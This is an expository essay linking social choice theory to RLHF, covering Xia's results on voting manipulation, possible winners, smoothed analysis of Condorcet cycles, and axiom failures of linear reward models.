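Critics object that fitting one reward model treats disagreement as noise. A random utility model doesn't require this, since its noise can represent differences in taste as well as mistakes. But the noise is independent across alternatives, so the model can't represent blocs whose members share a pattern of likes and dislikes. Mixtures of these models can, but they answer the objection only partly, because they still treat disagreement within each group as noise and someone has to decide how many groups to fit.

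Mixture models also leave open what to do about the disagreement they identify. The title of Xia's 2019 book, *Learning and Decision-Making from Rank Data*, names two tasks that he had formally separated five years earlier. In *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014) observed that earlier work estimated the parameters of a ranking model but might not show which decision to make. Their framework combines a statistical model of rankings, a set of possible decisions, and a loss function that measures how bad each decision would be if a given set of parameters were true. The voting rule picks the decision with the lowest expected loss, given the votes.

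They applied this to choosing a winner, with a loss of 0 if the chosen alternative is truly the best and 1 otherwise. They derived two voting rules, one from each of two ranking models. Both rules treat all voters alike and all alternatives alike, but can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. So a rule can be statistically optimal under its assumptions and still violate an axiom that many people want.

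In RLHF, fitting the reward model is the learning task, and training the language model to score well on it is closer to the decision. Dai and Fleisig complain that RLHF research has concentrated almost entirely on generalizing preferences to new responses and neglected how to combine them. Under the 2014 framework, developers would have to state their loss function openly. But Azari Soufiani and colleagues judge a decision against an objective truth, not by how well it satisfies people, so their framework suits questions of fact better than questions of value. When annotators disagree about values, there may be no true ranking for the loss function to refer to.

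One could instead try to maximize people's average satisfaction, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that average reward can't be learned from anonymous preferences. Even if developers correctly identified both groups in the five-person example, they would still have to choose whether to train the model to answer A (the majority's choice), to answer B (the Borda winner), or to give the two groups different answers.

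## How often do voting paradoxes and manipulation occur?

Arrow's theorem doesn't show how often people produce the profiles on which a voting rule fails. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a rule always names a single winner, lets any of three or more alternatives win, and has no dictator, then on some profile a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Their theorem likewise doesn't show how common these opportunities for manipulation are. Xia began studying that question as a doctoral student, working with Conitzer.

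### Coalitions that misreport

In *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* (2008), Xia and Conitzer considered voting rules under which each vote adds a list of scores to the totals, and the outcome depends only on the order of the totals. They knew of no commonly studied rule outside this class. They asked how large a coalition must be to change the winner by misreporting its preferences when n people vote at random.

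The threshold for the coalition's size is near √n. If the size grows no faster than n^p for some p below 1/2, the probability that the coalition can manipulate the result is at most of order n^(p − 1/2), which shrinks to zero. If the size grows at least as fast as n^p for some p above 1/2, the coalition can almost always make any possible winner win, even if its share of the electorate shrinks to zero. Its probability of failure is then at most of order e^(−c·n^(2p − 1)) for some positive constant c.

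The square root appears because random votes mostly cancel out. Suppose n = 10,000 people each vote for one of three alternatives at random. The difference between two alternatives' totals has a standard deviation of √(2n/3), or about 82 votes, so ten people can rarely close the gap, but a thousand almost always can.

This depends on the alternatives being about equally popular, as they are when all rankings are equally likely. If one alternative leads by five percentage points, its lead is 500 votes among 10,000 people and 50,000 among a million, so a coalition would have to grow in proportion to the electorate.

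Xia's *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022) later covered coalition sizes around the threshold. For many common rules and uniformly random votes, the probability that some coalition of B out of n voters can manipulate the result grows in proportion to B/√n until it levels off.

### Who can still win when rankings are incomplete?

Xia and Conitzer also studied elections in which people rank only some of the alternatives. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014) defines a possible winner as an alternative that wins under at least one way of completing everyone's rankings, and a necessary winner as one that wins under every way. Kathrin Konczak and Jérôme Lang had introduced both terms in 2005.

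Suppose three people rank A over B over C, and two others say only that they prefer B to A. Under the Borda rule, B wins 7 to 6 if the last two voters both rank C between B and A. If they both rank C first, A beats B 6 to 5. So A and B are possible winners, and there is no necessary winner. C can't win because it gets at most 4 points.

With many alternatives, these questions differ in difficulty. Under the Borda rule, a computer can check quickly whether c is a necessary winner. For each rival d, it completes every ranking to favor d over c as much as possible. If no rival can reach c's score, c must win. Finding out whether c is a possible winner is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. This is harder because c has to beat all its rivals at once, and a completion that lowers one rival may raise another. For the Copeland rule, both questions are hard.

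### An adversary and some noise

The 2008 theorems assume random votes and apply most clearly when every ranking is equally likely. Many researchers have criticized this assumption, called impartial culture, as unrealistic. In *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020), Xia replaced it with a method that Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng had invented to explain why some algorithms that are slow in the worst case run quickly in practice.

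An adversary first assigns each person a probability distribution over rankings, chosen from a fixed set of allowed distributions. Each person's ranking is then drawn independently from their distribution. The adversary can coordinate people's underlying preferences in any way, but can't control the noise. Xia requires the set to be mathematically closed, and every ranking's probability to be at or above a fixed positive minimum under every allowed distribution. The number of alternatives m stays fixed while the number of people n grows.

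He proved that if no mixture of the allowed distributions contains a Condorcet cycle, even one that runs through ties, the probability of a cycle is at most e^(−cn) for some positive constant c, whatever the adversary does. Otherwise, the adversary can keep the probability above some positive constant for infinitely many values of n.

To see the difference, suppose the noise replaces each person's ranking with a random one 20 percent of the time.

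- If the adversary must put A first in everyone's underlying ranking, each person prefers A to B with probability 0.9. With only 11 people, A loses a given head-to-head vote about 3 times in 10,000, and larger groups make this much rarer still.
- If the adversary can assign a third of the people to each of the rankings A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B, about 63 percent prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In a large group, a cycle is almost certain.
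- If the adversary can use only the first two of these rankings and gives each to half the people, there is no cycle without noise, because A ties with both B and C. The noise breaks these ties. About 14 percent of the time A beats B but loses to C, which completes a cycle, and this share does not shrink as the group grows.

So noise doesn't always remove paradoxes, and when the population is balanced on a tie it can create them.

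Xia's other main theorem concerns three requirements that seem modest. Anonymity means the voting rule treats all voters alike, neutrality means it treats all alternatives alike, and resolvability means it always picks exactly one winner. If one of two voters prefers a to b and the other prefers b to a, no rule can meet all three requirements, since nothing distinguishes a from b.

With three alternatives, this happens when renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the number of people with each ranking unchanged. The renaming divides the six rankings into two sets of three, and the counts within each set must be equal, so four equations must hold. If all rankings are equally likely, each equation holds with a probability of order n^(−1/2), and all four hold together with a probability of order n^(−2).

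In general, Xia considers groups of renamings that leave some mixture of the allowed distributions unchanged, and in which every alternative is moved by at least one renaming. Let L be the size of the smallest such group. The best rules fail with probability at most of order n^(−(L − 1)·m!/(2L)), and no rule can improve on this rate. If no such group exists, the probability of failure shrinks exponentially.

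Common ways of breaking ties do much worse. With the Borda rule and n people, using a fixed order of alternatives or one designated person's ballot can fail with a probability of order n^(−1/2). Xia proposed setting aside any rankings that equally many people submitted, then breaking ties with the most common one left. If the adversary can make all rankings equally likely, this fails with a probability of at most order n^(−m!/4) for m alternatives, which is the best possible rate when m is even. With four alternatives, the bound is of order n^(−6), so having 100 times as many people reduces it by a factor of a trillion, compared with a factor of ten for the common methods.

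Xia mostly left Arrow's theorem for later, noting only that majority voting avoids Arrow's impossibility where cycles vanish. *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022), by other researchers, uses a mildly restricted version of his model and finds that noise resolves the impossibility with high probability. It leaves open whether this holds if the theorem's conditions are slightly stronger.

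### How much does the choice of rule matter?

*The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms* (Xia, 2021) uses the same framework to compare voting rules on two criteria. The Condorcet criterion requires a rule to elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, and participation requires that no voter gets a better result by not voting. For a wide range of rules, the worst-case probability of violating participation shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2), since one voter can change the result only near a tie. The Condorcet criterion is a more serious problem. Depending on the rule and the allowed distributions, the probability of satisfying it may approach one, approach zero, or stay in between, as it does for the Borda rule under impartial culture.

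Xia also checked 315 sets of real election rankings. The Borda rule met the Condorcet criterion in 92.4 percent of them, compared with 96.8 percent for plurality and 99.7 percent for single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places. Standard reward learning follows the Borda rule under idealized conditions, but it may not overrule a majority favorite at the same rate of about 8 percent, because responses to a prompt may divide people quite differently than election candidates do.

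Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *How Likely Are Two Voting Rules Different?*, proved that for any fixed number of alternatives, two different scoring rules can pick different winners with a probability that does not vanish as the electorate grows, however similar their scores are. In most cases they studied, an adversary can even make one rule's winner the other rule's loser with non-vanishing probability. The theorem shows that adding voters doesn't guarantee agreement, but that probability may be small, so the theorem doesn't establish that the choice of rule usually matters.

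All these results keep the number of alternatives fixed. *Winning in the Limit* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which Xia co-authored, instead fixes the number of voters and lets the number of alternatives grow, assuming uniformly random rankings. One of its motivations is RLHF, which has relatively few voters and many more alternatives. In this setting, with high probability, whichever alternative wins, there is another that all the voters, or all but one, prefer to it.

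A small committee of alternatives can satisfy more voters than a single alternative. Lin and colleagues ask whether a committee of k alternatives can be chosen so that, for any alternative outside it, at least a share α of voters prefer some member of the committee. For a large enough fixed electorate, such a committee almost certainly exists when α is below 1 − 1/k, and almost certainly doesn't when α is above it. Five alternatives can therefore satisfy nearly 80 percent of voters in this sense. If those voters must all prefer the same member, the threshold is only 1/2 − 1/(2k), or 40 percent for five alternatives. For RLHF, this suggests that a few varied responses could serve people much better than any single one when their tastes have nothing in common, though real tastes usually overlap.

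Voters may also disagree because they have different information. *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studies a choice between two alternatives when people receive noisy signals about a fact. In one example, a community must decide whether to accept restrictions during a pandemic. Everyone wants them only if the risk is high. When the risk is high, 90 percent of people receive a "high" signal, but 60 percent do so even when it is low. If everyone votes according to their signal, a large community will almost always accept the restrictions, even when the risk is low.

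The proposed remedy is a poll before the binding vote. People report their signals in the poll, see the totals, and then vote for what they now think best. If both levels of risk were equally likely at the start, they should vote for the restrictions only when more than about 77 percent of poll responses favor them. Han and colleagues prove that this behavior is approximately stable even against groups of voters who deviate together. Every approximately stable outcome of this kind leads, with probability approaching one, to the decision the majority would make if it knew the facts. In their experiments with AI voters, those using a reasoning model also did better with two rounds when the signals were biased.

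### Why can a reward model overrule everyone?

Other researchers have found failures in reward learning that are worse than a Condorcet cycle. Ge and colleagues, whose 2024 paper introduced axioms for reward models, showed that a reward model can score b above a even though everyone prefers a to b. This can't happen under the Borda rule, where a would always have more points. The failure arises because their reward model is linear. It scores each response by a weighted sum of its features, so it can't give every response the score that fits best.

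Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, illustrate the problem with an example that has one voter and a limit on the size of the model's weights. Suppose the responses a, b and c have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1), and the voter's own weights are 0.5 and 1. The voter values the responses at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, and so prefers c to b. But if the model's weights must have length one, the best fit to all three comparisons gives rewards of about 1, 0 and −0.09, which ranks b above c. Response a differs from b and c much more than they differ from each other, so the fit puts nearly all of the limited weight on the first feature.

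With several voters, no explicit limit is necessary, because when people disagree about a pair, the training loss penalizes a large reward difference in either direction. More flexible reward models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for some simple neural networks of fixed width. Better data may help. They also show that unanimity holds for linear rewards if the comparisons have equal length and point evenly in all directions in the feature space. Even then, the rewards can conflict with the majority.

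They also treat the principles of a written constitution as the voters. On this interpretation, a response could get a higher reward than another despite being less helpful and more toxic.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measure how much linear rewards must be corrected to prevent such failures. They add a separate correction to each response's reward and look for the smallest total correction that makes the rewards respect unanimous and majority preferences. Where majority preferences form cycles, they drop some of the majority requirements. If the rewards must differ by a fixed margin, the total correction can grow with the square of the number of responses.

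These corrections do not help with responses that nobody has judged. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed another method that also penalizes the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a real dataset with separate labels from each annotator, its linear rewards violated the axioms 16 percent less often than those of a linear Bradley–Terry model. The impossibility proofs rely on specially constructed examples, so they do not establish how common the failures are. Xia's smoothed analysis addresses this kind of question for voting rules.

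### Are majority cycles common in alignment?

Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree about whether RLHF can respect majority preferences. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu and colleagues found that Condorcet cycles are almost certain when there are many responses. When a cycle exists, no reward function can agree with every majority. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao and colleagues found that RLHF respects majorities under assumptions they consider realistic.

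Liu and colleagues assume that annotators' rankings are independent and uniformly random. With three annotators and three responses, the probability of a cycle is 1 in 18. But 300 responses contain 100 separate sets of three, and the probability that none of these has a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3 percent. The result therefore depends on having many responses and on no response being better than another. The assumption that no response is better is doubtful, because two annotators with random rankings would agree only half the time, while OpenAI's contractors agreed on about 73 percent of comparisons. A cycle among 300 responses may also involve only poor ones.

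According to Hollender and Kraiczy, Xiao and colleagues analyze RLHF when a single annotator labels each comparison, so each recorded majority is one person's choice. If these choices form a consistent ranking, the top response wins all its comparisons, the next wins all but one, and so on. The Borda count therefore reproduces the ranking. If the choices form a cycle, the requirement to follow a majority ranking doesn't apply.

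The two results are therefore compatible, but the recorded majority may differ from the majority of the population. In the earlier example, three people rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. If one randomly chosen person labels each pair, A wins both of its comparisons only 36 percent of the time, B wins both of its comparisons 40 percent of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24 percent of the time. A reward model that fit these labels perfectly could still often favor B, although most people prefer A.

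### Do Xia's theorems apply to RLHF?

Besides a fixed set of alternatives and complete rankings, most of Xia's theorems assume that the number of voters grows without limit.

| Result | People | Alternatives | What people report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation by coalitions | Growing number | Fixed number | Full rankings |
| Possible and necessary winners | Any number | Any number | Partial rankings |
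| Smoothed analysis of cycles and axioms | Growing number | Fixed number | Full rankings |
| Differences between voting rules | Growing number | Fixed number | Full rankings |
| Small committees | Fixed number | Growing number | Full rankings |
| Two-round voting | Growing number | Two | One choice per round |

The coalition theorem applies poorly to RLHF because a single annotator decides each pair's label, however many annotators the developer employs. Possible and necessary winners suit incomplete data better, but a necessary winner will rarely exist when each annotator makes so few comparisons. The definitions also don't cover responses outside a fixed list.

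The smoothed theorems could still describe a narrower case where the voters are all of a model's users and the alternatives are a handful of responses to one prompt. Cycles would then be very unlikely unless the users' underlying preferences were cyclical or close to a tie. The theorems also allow for shared biases, such as a liking for long answers, because the adversary can build these into everyone's underlying preferences. But developers have only a few judgments from a small sample of users, not the rankings of all users, and sampling errors may matter more than the paradoxes.

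It is also unclear whether average behavior is the right standard. Xia writes that worst-case analysis may suit rare, high-stakes decisions such as political elections, and offers smoothed analysis for frequent, low-stakes ones. A single comparison in RLHF has low stakes, but the reward model trained on all of them influences the answers every user receives.
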